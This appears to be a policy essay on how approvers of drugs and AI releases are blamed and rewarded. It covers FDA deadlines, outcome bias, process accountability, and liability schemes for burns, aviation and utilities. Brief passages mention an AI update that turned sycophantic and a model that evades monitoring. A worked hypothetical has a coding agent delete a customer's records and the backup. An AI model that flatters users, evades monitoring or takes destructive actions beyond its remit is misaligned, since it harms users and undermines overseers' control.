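In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* finds that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. If earlier trends had continued, they would have fallen to 20.4 months anyway, so the law accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

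*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) points out that anyone can see an agency miss a deadline, and that politicians can quickly cut its funding in response. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that the FDA's main penalty for missing a deadline was criticism, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups all weigh in once the deadline arrives. He also warned that errors grow faster than the penalty, so doubling it could quadruple their size.

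In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. In the version they published in March 2008, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

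The FDA disputed the data, saying its own records showed different approval times. Woodcock insisted that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In July, Carpenter conceded that the researchers had missed four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

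Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially. Reviewers may also need all the time they have for the hardest cases. If so, the drugs they approve just before the deadline would have more problems later even if the deadline didn't cause them.

Using data from a longer period, Carpenter and colleagues again found that approvals bunched just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They also found signs that the rush cut short the final discussions about warnings and risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the relationship between deadline approvals and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically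 significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he wasn't a neutral party either.

The deadlines clearly made the FDA faster, but it is uncertain whether they made its decisions worse. Even if they did, one would have to weigh the extra safety problems against the benefit to patients who got good drugs months earlier. A deadline is a crude correction because it penalises justified delays as much as needless ones. It suits an approver who tends to hold back, but it would probably make an AI developer that already leans towards release even more lenient.

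### Workers who ignored good AI advice

People may also hold back from using an AI system because they worry about how relying on it will look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, workers gave their own answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could switch if the two differed. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. On their own, the workers were right about 55% of the time, and none was as accurate as the AI.

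The job paid $10, and the best workers were more likely to be offered it again for $20. A human resources specialist scored every worker. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what the specialist would see, and they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same AI.

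Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of pictures. When the specialist could see it, they switched on 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They hadn't become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The loss was about as large as if they had ignored the AI in a random one in seven of the cases where they would have followed it.

Half of the workers whose switching was visible also learned that the specialist had heard about their good track record. This reassurance made no difference, and some workers explained that it raised the standard they felt they had to meet. Their worry had some basis. When Almog later rehired some of them to rate other workers, with pay that depended on choosing accurate partners, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer.

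In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own answer. If each switch is penalised 0.36 times as much as a wrong answer, which is roughly the penalty the raters imposed, the worker should switch only when less than 49% sure. Workers' behaviour changed much less than this, so most either expected a lighter penalty or didn't respond fully to it.

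These people were using an AI system, not approving one, and little was at stake. Even so, Almog's results suggest that something like the extra blame for deferring to a machine exists. Lehner and Yeo had to invent that blame in the earlier radiology example. The results also show how an approver might underestimate a tool. If a hospital runs a trial in which supervisors can see how often each clinician follows the AI, clinicians may follow it less than they would in private. In Almog's experiment, the AI improved accuracy by about 24 percentage points when switching was private and 20 when it was visible. An approver who saw only the second figure would underestimate the benefit by about a seventh.

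### Investigations, lawsuits and bills in 2026

Visible harm carried greater legal risk for AI developers in 2026. In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

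The company pays a fine, but an executive has to testify in person, so the inquiry increases the share of blame an approver can expect to bear. The inquiry also demands documents. A record of careful reasoning can protect an approver whose decision turns out badly, but a reviewer's written doubts can become evidence against a company that released the model anyway. Executives could respond by taking doubts more seriously, or by discouraging staff from writing them down.

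On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Because it targets development as a whole, it gives an approver little reason to decide any particular case more carefully. It may also lead executives to say less about risk in public.

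Members of Congress have made three major AI proposals, none of which is law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Several states have passed their own laws, including one that will require outside audits.

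This doesn't mean that developers now hold models back too long. The company in the last section's example accepted almost five times too much risk. It would become too cautious only if its share of the harm rose from a twentieth to more than a quarter. If it had to pay for all of the harm, its threshold would be about 0.25%, a quarter of what it should be.

Hospital managers read the same headlines, though, and the manager in the earlier example already leaned towards delay. News of subpoenas and lawsuits might move a lenient developer closer to the right threshold, but it might also make an overcautious hospital even more cautious.

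### Would a government approver behave like the FDA?

If Schiff's bill passed, government officials would become approvers of advanced models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) concluded that simply copying the FDA's approval process would suit such models badly. The product is hard to define. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and the harms can spread beyond the people who use the model. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that build, adapt and deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests.

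These difficulties would also affect officials' incentives, some favouring delay and others approval. An official can always justify asking for one more test when nobody can estimate the risk, and no one can prove the test was unnecessary, so delay is easy to defend. When several companies contribute to a harm, it is harder to trace to the official who approved the original model, which favours approval. If officials had to approve new models but not updates, a bad update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 would not be their mistake.

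The people harmed by a delay would differ too. A patient has rarely heard of a drug that the FDA is still reviewing, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and many would know that the government was holding back the next version. The chatbots' developers are rich and can complain loudly, much as the patient groups in Carpenter's study did. An official might therefore be less cautious about a popular chatbot than the FDA was about drugs in the 1960s. But an official reviewing a model that would mainly help scientists find treatments years later would have the same incentives as the FDA did then, because the people who stand to benefit don't know that they would.

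The FDA had cleared over 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). Each device has a set medical purpose, which makes it easier to test than a general model that people can use for almost anything. *Certified Safe* recommends that the government seriously consider approval regulation for the most capable models, but only after it has laid the groundwork.

### When waiting is the right choice

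Waiting to learn more makes sense when a release could do permanent damage and a delay only postpones the benefits. The clearest example, from *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024), is a model that anyone can download. Copies can spread around the world, so one bad release could pose a risk indefinitely.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing a flawed model causes a loss of 99, and each month of delay causes a loss of 1 if the model is sound. A month of testing finds 90% of flaws and raises no false alarms. Releasing now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95. Waiting a month has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from delaying a sound model, plus 0.05 × 0.1 × 99 ≈ 0.50 from flaws that the test misses. The table compares this case with two variations. In the second row, the developer can withdraw the model quickly, which limits the loss from a flaw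 to 9. In the third, the harm is permanent, but a month of testing has already found nothing, so the chance of a flaw has fallen to about 0.5%.

| Situation | Expected cost of releasing now | Expected cost of testing for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, no test yet | 4.95 | 1.45 |
| Harm the developer can cut short | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Permanent harm, after one clean month | 0.52 | 1.05 |

The first month of testing is worth the wait because the harm would be permanent. If the developer could cut the harm short, it should instead release the model and watch it closely. The second month isn't worth it even for permanent harm, because there is little left to find. Irreversibility therefore justifies a delay only if the approver will learn something from it. An approver who fears blame still has a reason to ask for the second month, since another clean result makes any later accusation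 easier to answer.

The calculation assumes that the test works and that the approver has a reasonable idea of the chance of a flaw. If the test found only 1% of flaws, even the first month of testing would do more harm than good. When nobody has a good estimate of that chance, as Carpenter and Ezell fear, an approver may reasonably lean further towards waiting, but should still be able to say what they expect to learn.

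### When delay does lasting damage

Approving a drug later doesn't help patients who died while it was under review, so for such cases the calculation should set the harm from delay much higher than 1. If a medical AI would save 200 lives a month but has a 1% chance of a flaw that would kill 10,000 people, a month of perfect testing would prevent 100 expected deaths and cause about 198. The flaw would kill far more people than a month's delay, but it is too unlikely to justify the wait.

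The COVID vaccines are the best recent example of a fast decision that turned out well. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) concluded that accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it improved health and changed the course of the economy. The FDA had told companies early what evidence it would need, and its staff worked around the clock to check the results. So an approver can sometimes shorten a delay by working faster, without accepting more risk. The vaccines may be an unusual case, though, since few products can do so much good in their first few months.

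Delay can also make later AI systems more dangerous. Kembery and colleagues argue that safety researchers need substantial access to current models, and that restricting it while the models are still fairly low-risk could waste a critical period. This argument supports early access for researchers much more than release to everyone.

Another objection is that people who can't get a careful developer's model will use a worse one. Similarly, Mulligan argues that patients waiting for a drug often turn to treatments outside the FDA's control, some unsafe or useless, so an analysis that ignores this will underestimate the harm from delay. Suppose a careful developer's model would harm 1% of its users and a rival's would harm 3%. If more than a third of the careful developer's users switched to the rival while they waited, holding the model back would do more harm than releasing it.

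That argument works best for ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, which rise with the number of users. It works less well for harms that one malicious person could cause, because that person can already use the rival's model whether or not ordinary users switch. It hardly applies when the delayed model is dangerous because it can do something no rival's model can. Developers also profit from believing the argument, so an approver should ask for an estimate of how many users would leave and what they would use instead. Even if every domestic developer had to follow the same rule, users could turn to foreign models or ones they had already downloaded.

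## Judging reviewers by their decisions rather than by outcomes

Approvers who fear blame have to guess how others will later judge their decisions. Those people usually know the result, and a bad result can make a sensible decision look foolish. This tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time is called outcome bias. An organisation can reduce it by recording how people reach each decision and having someone grade the record without knowing the result.

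### How the result changes the verdict

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation.

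When the operation succeeded, raters gave the decision an average of 0.85, close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". When the man died, the average was −0.05, which means that raters judged operating to be no better than not operating. The physician had the same information in both versions.

Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the gap. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the scenario with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version, and found a wider gap.

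| Experiment | Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

People were harder on physicians than on patients when the operation failed. People who approve AI deployments are more like the physicians, because they take risks on behalf of others.

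People can show outcome bias even when they disapprove of it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but they still gave better ratings to decisions that turned out well. In the larger experiment, only 44 people thought outcomes should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). So asking a review committee to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough to prevent the bias.

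Outcomes can still be fair evidence when nobody knows what the approver knew. Suppose nine in ten approvers are careful and release systems with a 2% risk of serious harm, while the tenth is careless and releases systems with a 15% risk. If a release does serious harm and the approver left no record, the chance that this approver was careless rises from 10% to about 45%. Suspicion is reasonable, although the approver was still more likely careful than not. A good record lets people check whether the approver was careful, so careful approvers have a reason to keep one.

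Outcome bias can also affect how people judge cautious choices. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a sure $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. But people rarely learn how a system that was held back would have turned out, so reviewers get most of their undeserved blame for approvals.

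They also get most of the undeserved credit, so outcome bias doesn't always make approvers more cautious. After five releases, about 44% of the careless approvers in the example would have had no failures, and about 10% of the careful ones would have had at least one. A company that judged them by results would reward many careless approvers and punish some careful ones.

### When accountability makes people think harder

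Having to explain a decision can improve it, but only under fairly specific conditions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded from a review of the research that people think most self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about both accuracy and how the judgement was reached, and has a legitimate reason to ask. People should also not know the audience's views, because otherwise they can simply agree with them.

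Accountability that begins after the decision can backfire. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock says that people who can't undo a decision put most of their effort into explaining why they were right and their critics wrong. An inquiry that begins only after an AI system has done harm is likely to get this response.

In laboratory experiments, people who must justify their process often do better than people who answer only for results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list benefits including more accurate probability estimates and less willingness to keep investing in failing projects. One explanation is that telling people to be right puts them under stress without showing them how.

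However, experimenters usually don't tell participants what the evaluators consider a good process, so participants have to prepare for any reasonable objection and think more broadly. Employees usually know which procedures their managers approve of, and may follow a poor one because it is easy to defend. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) found evidence of this in a prediction task. People accountable for their process tended to stick too closely to the rules, while people accountable for outcomes tended to stray too far from them. A group's norms could weaken either tendency, so the same system may work differently in different teams.

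Someone reviewing an AI deployment could make the first mistake by running every test in the safety framework without asking what the tests leave out. OpenAI's launch tests for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, for example, did not cover sycophancy. More documentation won't necessarily help. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) found that people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information. A reviewer who expects questions about a 300-page safety file may feel obliged to give every page some weight.

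*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that holding people accountable for their process helped when they could add up separate clues, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. The meaning of AI safety evidence often depends on other evidence in this way. For example, a model's hacking ability is more worrying if the model can also evade monitoring.

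The strongest evidence against judging process alone comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people to be accountable for their reasoning process, their accuracy or both. The average forecasts of the group accountable for accuracy had an error score of 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the group accountable for both and 0.330 for the group accountable for process.

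This result probably applies only partly to AI approvers. The forecasters had up to 137 questions and regular results to learn from. Approvers may make only a few major decisions a year, and any harm may take years to appear, so luck affects their record much more. Half of the process score rewarded activity, such as clicking on news stories and adding links, rather than the quality of the reasoning. Even so, the tournament suggests that a company should check its reviewers' estimates against results wherever it has enough of them.

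The one clear advantage of process accountability in the tournament was that it led people to share knowledge more effectively. Their written reasons did more to improve other people's forecasts. At an AI developer, a good record of a reviewer's reasons could similarly help the next reviewer, even if nobody grades it.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cautions that unless accountability helps people analyse evidence better, it can only change which errors they make, by making them more or less willing to raise an alarm. But that change may be what is needed for an approver who is blamed more for one kind of error than the other.

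### A procedure for AI releases

Before deciding, the approver should complete a record, and someone outside the release team should lock and date it. The record should contain:

- the evidence, including any tests that staff skipped or cut short;
- each reviewer's estimate of the probability of serious harm, written before they see one another's estimates;
- rough costs for a wrong approval and a wrong delay, and the approval threshold they imply;
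- any dissent, in the dissenter's own words, with the approver's reply;
- the alternatives, such as a staged release or more testing, and what the approver would expect to learn from them;
- the signs that would lead the approver to reverse the decision, and the date of the next check.

The approver should add an entry whenever they reconsider a decision. Managers of the Dragon Bravo Fire twice reaffirmed their strategy without recording any reassessment, so a later reader can't tell how carefully the managers thought about it.

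A few months later, three people who took no part in the decision should grade the record separately. An administrator first removes names and anything that reveals the outcome. Each grader reads the evidence and writes down an estimate of the risk before seeing the reviewers' estimates. The graders then judge whether the evidence was adequate for a decision of this size, whether the reviewers' estimates were reasonable, whether the approver answered the dissent, and whether the decision followed from the estimates and costs.

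The approver should know from the start that this may happen, but not who the graders will be. If the company draws them at random from a pool of people with different views, the approver can't write the record to please them. The pool should include outsiders, since colleagues may share the approver's blind spots or also want the launch to go ahead.

The graders should review holds and uneventful releases as well as failures. If a company sends them only releases that went wrong, they know the outcome without being told, and approvers learn that no one will examine their other decisions. Suppose a company approves 32 releases in a year and holds eight, and two of the approvals end in serious harm. The graders could examine both failures, along with a random sample of six of the other 30 approvals and four of the holds. If each of the three graders needs half a day per record, reviewing these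 12 records takes a total of 18 working days a year.

Well-known incidents are harder to disguise. Anyone who follows AI would recognise the GPT-4o update from its test results. The surest way to hide an outcome from graders is to have them examine the record before the outcome occurs, ideally within days of the decision. If they grade a decision later, the company can ask them afterwards to guess what happened. If they guess much better than chance, the outcome was not hidden, and the company should give their grades less weight.

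The people who judge an approver's decision should not know the outcome, but engineers who investigate a failure need to know everything about it, and the company should use what they find to improve its tests and its estimates for later models. A separate group should therefore grade the decision. If the graders conclude that an approver decided well but the model did serious harm, the company may have been unlucky, or its standard tests may have a gap that even a careful person would have missed.

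### Two releases graded both ways

A hypothetical developer releases two AI agents that write and run code for businesses. For each agent, a wrong approval would do society 20 units of harm and a wrong delay would do 1, so the approval threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The first agent goes through six weeks of testing. Reviewers put the chance of serious harm at 2%, but one tester puts it at 4% because the agent sometimes misreads instructions about which files to delete. The approver replies that even 4% is below the threshold, limits the first stage to 50 customers, and requires a backup of their files. In the second week, the agent deletes a customer's records along with the backup, which nobody had expected it to reach.

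The second agent gets one week of testing because the launch date is fixed, and staff skip the tests on deletion. Only one tester gives a figure for the risk, which is 15%. The approver writes "risk acceptable, proceed" without replying to the tester, and nothing goes wrong.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 2% | 15% |
| Expected cost of releasing | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| Expected cost of holding back | 0.98 | 0.85 |
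| Outcome | Serious harm | No harm |
| Likely verdict if graders know the outcome | Ignored a clear warning | Good commercial judgement |
| Likely verdict if they don't | Sound approval | Careless approval |

Approving the first agent was a sound decision, even though the accident makes the dissenting tester look right. If the company held back a hundred systems like the first agent, it would lose about 98 units to prevent a loss of 40 from two accidents. If it released a hundred systems like the second, it would lose about 300 units, compared with 85 if it held them back. The company should correct the second approver now, before the mistake does any harm.

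Graders might still criticise the first approver, for instance for not checking whether the agent could reach the backup. This criticism is fair if a careful person would have checked at the time. To find out, the company could give the same record to other graders, whose instructions don't mention backups, and count how many raise the issue.

### Liability for prescribed burns

Some laws already try to protect people who take sensible risks. Land managers in the United States light prescribed burns to clear vegetation that could fuel a wildfire, and neighbours may sue if a burn escapes.

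States use different liability standards for escaped fires, as Science 2.0 explains. Under strict liability, burners pay for any damage, however careful they were. Under simple negligence, the most common standard, they pay if the injured person shows that the burners failed to take reasonable care. Under gross negligence, burners who followed the regulations pay only if the injured person shows reckless disregard.

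*Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management* (Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter, 2015) compared private burning in neighbouring counties with different liability laws. Landowners burned significantly more hectares where they were liable only for gross negligence than where they were liable for simple negligence (P = 0.046). The California Fire Science Consortium's summary of the work, *Easing Prescribed Fire Liability Laws Increases its Use as a Management Tool* (2020), adds that states with gross negligence laws had more prescribed fires on average and burned a larger share of their forest, range and pasture.

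The P value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence is moderate. Comparing neighbours helps rule out differences in climate and vegetation, but states where burning is popular may also be more likely to pass lenient laws. The extra burning was probably useful on the whole. Weir, Kreuter and colleagues (2019), in *Liability and Prescribed Fire*, found that fear of liability is a major deterrent, although the risk from escaped fires doesn't justify the belief that burning is dangerous. But a rise in hectares burned doesn't show whether careless burning also rose.

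Simple negligence judges conduct instead of results, but it still deters careful burners because a court hears a case only after a fire has escaped, and everyone in the courtroom knows that it did. In the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, a failed operation lowered the physician's rating by 1.36 points. A drop of that size could move a rating from "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" to slightly incorrect, but not to "incorrect and inexcusable". A gross negligence standard therefore allows for some outcome bias without making careful burners liable, though it also lets some people who were careless, but not reckless, escape liability.

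Florida and Georgia limit liability to gross negligence only for certified burn managers who prepare and document a burn in detail. Wonkka and colleagues recommend combining lower liability with safety rules like these. They found no significant difference in burning between counties with extra regulations and counties with only basic ones (P = 0.24), so the rules may not discourage burning much. An AI law could similarly limit liability for developers that complete a decision record before each release and let outsiders grade a sample of those records.

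### Protected reports in aviation

US aviation has protections for people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report errors and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA runs the system because pilots might not trust the FAA, which can punish them.

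A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA finds out another way. The FAA can still record the violation. The pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years, and the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

These terms give pilots a reason to report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace doesn't know whether a controller noticed, and reporting it loses them nothing and may spare them a penalty. The FAA gives up some penalties, and the industry learns about mistakes it would otherwise miss. But because people choose whether to report, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a mistake is.

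Because accidents are excluded, outcomes still matter. If two pilots made the same error, only the one lucky enough to avoid an accident would qualify for the waiver. The exclusion is probably necessary for public support, since few people would accept an automatic waiver after a fatal crash. It also means the system works best for near misses.

AI developers could use a similar system for reviewers who discover a mistake after a release, such as a test that had run on an older version of the model. The company would agree not to penalise reviewers for an error if they report it within ten days. An outside body should hold the reports, for the same reason that NASA does. Deliberate concealment should remain punishable, as the Cruise case suggests, and a reviewer who reports someone else's misconduct would also need whistleblower protection.

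### California's utilities

California has tried to protect companies that follow an approved safety plan. Its courts generally make an electric utility pay for property damage when its equipment starts a wildfire, even if the utility was careful. The utility can pass the cost on to its customers only if regulators find that it acted prudently. In January 2019 the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), filed for bankruptcy because of its potential liability for fires, including the Camp Fire.

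That July the state passed AB 1054, which created a fund of about $21 billion to pay wildfire claims, with shareholders and customers each contributing about half. The law also lets utilities apply for a yearly safety certificate. To get one, a utility must be carrying out an approved plan for preventing wildfires, and it must have a safety committee on its board and executive pay that rewards safety.

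If a certified utility's equipment starts a fire, regulators presume that it acted prudently unless someone raises serious doubt. If they find that it was imprudent, the law caps how much it must repay the fund, unless it consciously or wilfully disregarded safety.

Regulators issue the certificate before they know whether there will be a fire, so outcome bias can't affect their decision. But they judge the utility's general plan, and a company with a good plan can still maintain a particular line badly. Southern California Edison held a valid certificate when the Eaton Fire, which destroyed more than 9,000 buildings, broke out in January 2025. Edison has said its equipment may have started the fire. The certificate shows only that Edison met the state's requirements, so if its equipment did start the fire, investigators still have to establish how Edison handled that equipment.

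Utilities can also reduce the risk by shutting off power in dry, windy weather. In one shut-off in October 2019, PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 customer accounts, or roughly two million people. Food spoiled, businesses closed, and people who depended on electric medical equipment had to find power elsewhere. A customer sued over the losses, arguing that the shut-offs were necessary only because PG&E had neglected its lines. In 2023 the California Supreme Court blocked the suit because it would interfere with the state regulator's authority.

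Suppose a fire would cost society 10 billion dollars, all paid by the utility. A shut-off would cost customers 1 billion dollars but the utility only 0.1 billion. The utility should keep the power on if the risk of a fire is below 1/11, or about 9%. If it considers only its own costs, it will switch off the power whenever the risk is above 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. When the risk is between about 1% and 9%, customers therefore pay for shut-offs they would be better off without.

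If legal protection reduced the utility's loss from a fire to 1 billion, its threshold would rise to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, which is the right level for society. But the utility would bear only a tenth of the cost of either mistake, so it would have less reason to trim trees and replace old equipment. The plan is meant to make up for this by requiring that work directly. Alternatively, making the utility pay the full 1 billion for a shut-off would correct the threshold without weakening its reason to prevent fires.

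California has taken a small step in that direction. After the October 2019 shut-off, PG&E gave affected households a $100 credit and small businesses $250, about $86 million in all. Regulators later fined it $106 million for how it had handled that autumn's shut-offs, including failures to warn customers, and counted the credits towards the fine. But they were penalising PG&E for handling the shut-offs badly, rather than charging it for the full cost of each one.

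### Objections to protecting careful approvers

A serious objection, illustrated by the utility example, is that protection can shelter carelessness. An approver who is protected as long as the paperwork is in order has little reason to look for dangers it doesn't mention. Random grading helps, because a careless approver can get a bad grade even when nothing goes wrong. Protection should also depend on the particular decision instead of a general certificate, and an approver who hides evidence or ignores a known danger should lose it.

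Another objection is that approvers will write records for lawyers. They may list every conceivable risk, so that nobody can accuse them of missing one, and leave out the doubts that mattered. The FTC's demand for AI companies' safety documents makes this more likely. Numerical estimates make evasion harder, because "a 3% risk" commits a reviewer to more than "some residual risk". Graders can also mark down a record that lists 50 risks without ranking them. An auditor could occasionally compare a record with the team's messages from the same week to see whether the record left out a serious argument.

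Lawmakers could go further and keep these records out of court. That would encourage candour, but it could also deprive injured people of the evidence they need. A narrower rule would protect reviewers' opinions and estimates while leaving the test results available. But a reviewer's written estimate may be the best proof that a company knew about a danger, so the protection should end if a judge finds signs that the company concealed a danger or recklessly ignored it.

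Injured people need compensation whether or not anyone made a bad decision. In the earlier example, the customer lost records to the agent's deletion even if the approval was sound. The developer can pay for the damage without punishing the approver, much as California's fund can pay wildfire victims before regulators decide whether a utility was prudent. Paying for the damage also keeps the developer motivated to make its models safer. But a developer that pays for all the harm may become too cautious about deployment, and its executives may pressure approvers to be just as cautious, regardless of how the approvers' records are graded.

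## Making unseen costs count for the reviewer

Grading decisions without knowing the outcome protects approvers from undeserved blame, but it doesn't make them consider losses they never hear about. In *An Alternative Incentive Structure for Wildfire Management on National Forest Land* (2005), Donovan and Brown proposed including one such loss, the forgone benefits of fire, in a fire manager's budget. This idea suits approvers who are too cautious, but a developer that already releases too readily needs to make its approvers consider a different loss.

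### A budget that charges for lost benefits

When Donovan and Brown wrote, Forest Service managers had two reasons to fight fires too hard. Since 1908 the agency had been able to overspend on firefighting and get the money from Congress afterwards. A manager who spent less on a fire couldn't use the savings for anything else, so an extra crew or aircraft was effectively free. Managers also had instructions to ignore a fire's benefits when they chose a strategy, except under a programme that covered a small part of the agency's land.

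Donovan and Brown argued that an extra dollar of firefighting is worth spending only if it prevents at least a dollar of net damage, which is the harm a fire does minus the good it does. To give managers a reason to follow this rule, they proposed the following budget:

$$\text{budget} = K + \text{carryover} + bA$$

K is a fixed sum for the year. The carryover is any surplus or deficit from earlier years, so a manager can save money in a quiet season and spend it in a bad one. The last term adds b dollars for each of the A hectares that burn.

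Paying a forest manager for burned land effectively charges the manager for suppressing fires. Suppose a forest has a base budget of $50,000, and a fire starts that would burn 1,000 hectares if nobody fought it. Each burned hectare does $50 of good, so b is $50. If the manager does nothing, the budget rises to $100,000. If the manager spends $20,000 and holds the fire to 900 hectares, the payment is $45,000, which leaves $75,000 after the crews' costs. That is $25,000 less than if the manager had done nothing. Of that difference, $20,000 paid for the crews and $5,000 is the good the fire would have done on the 100 hectares they kept from burning.

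The charge comes to $250 for each hectare saved. A manager who wants to keep money for later fires will pay it only if burning would do more than $250 of damage per hectare. With a fixed budget and no payment for burned land, that threshold would be $200. With emergency money, almost any damage would justify the spending. The money stays in the firefighting budget, so managers don't get richer by letting land burn.

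### What happens if the rate is wrong

The table shows the same fire with three different payments, when the true benefit is $50 a hectare.

| Payment per burned hectare | Charge for saving 100 hectares | Damage per hectare that justifies suppression |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $200 |
| $50 | $25,000 | $250 |
| $300 | $50,000 | $500 |

With no payment, managers put out fires that would do $200 to $250 of damage per hectare, although society would be better off letting them burn. With a $300 payment, managers let fires burn that they should stop. For example, stopping a fire that would do $400 of damage per hectare costs society $250 per hectare in crews and lost benefits, so letting it burn wastes $150 per hectare.

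The value of a healthier forest is hard to price, so Donovan and Brown suggested using what the agency would pay to get the same benefits another way. At the time, a deliberate burn cost roughly $100 an acre, or about $250 a hectare, and thinning cost at least five times as much, so the $50 in their example is only an illustration. However, the price of a substitute overstates the benefit on land that nobody would have paid to treat.

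Under a single rate, a mild fire that clears brush also counts the same as one that kills every tree. Donovan and Brown would let the rate vary by location but not by the fire's intensity. They relied on managers to weigh the damage, which works only if managers estimate it well. More burning would also mean more escaped fires, so they wanted managers protected from undue consequences when a fire did unexpected damage, similar to the protection that liability cover gives for prescribed burns.

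The fixed sum is also hard to set. Past spending is a poor guide because the old incentives inflated it. Donovan and Brown applied their formula to 1994 through 2002, when suppression cost an average of $498 million a year. To match that average, a payment of $75 an acre would have needed a national base budget of $129 million, and a payment of $25 would have needed one of $375 million. Either way, budgets would have varied less from year to year than actual spending did, so managers would have had to save for bad seasons.

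Managers will save only if they trust the rules. They have little reason to economise in a good season if they expect Congress to rescue them in a bad one, and they will spend any surplus they expect to lose.

### What became of the proposal

No agency seems to have adopted the full scheme. Donovan and Brown expected resistance and suggested starting with the carryover alone, or with a trial in one region. Three years later, Donovan, Brown and Dale wrote in *Incentives and wildfire management in the United States* (2008) that policymakers had still not focused clearly on incentives.

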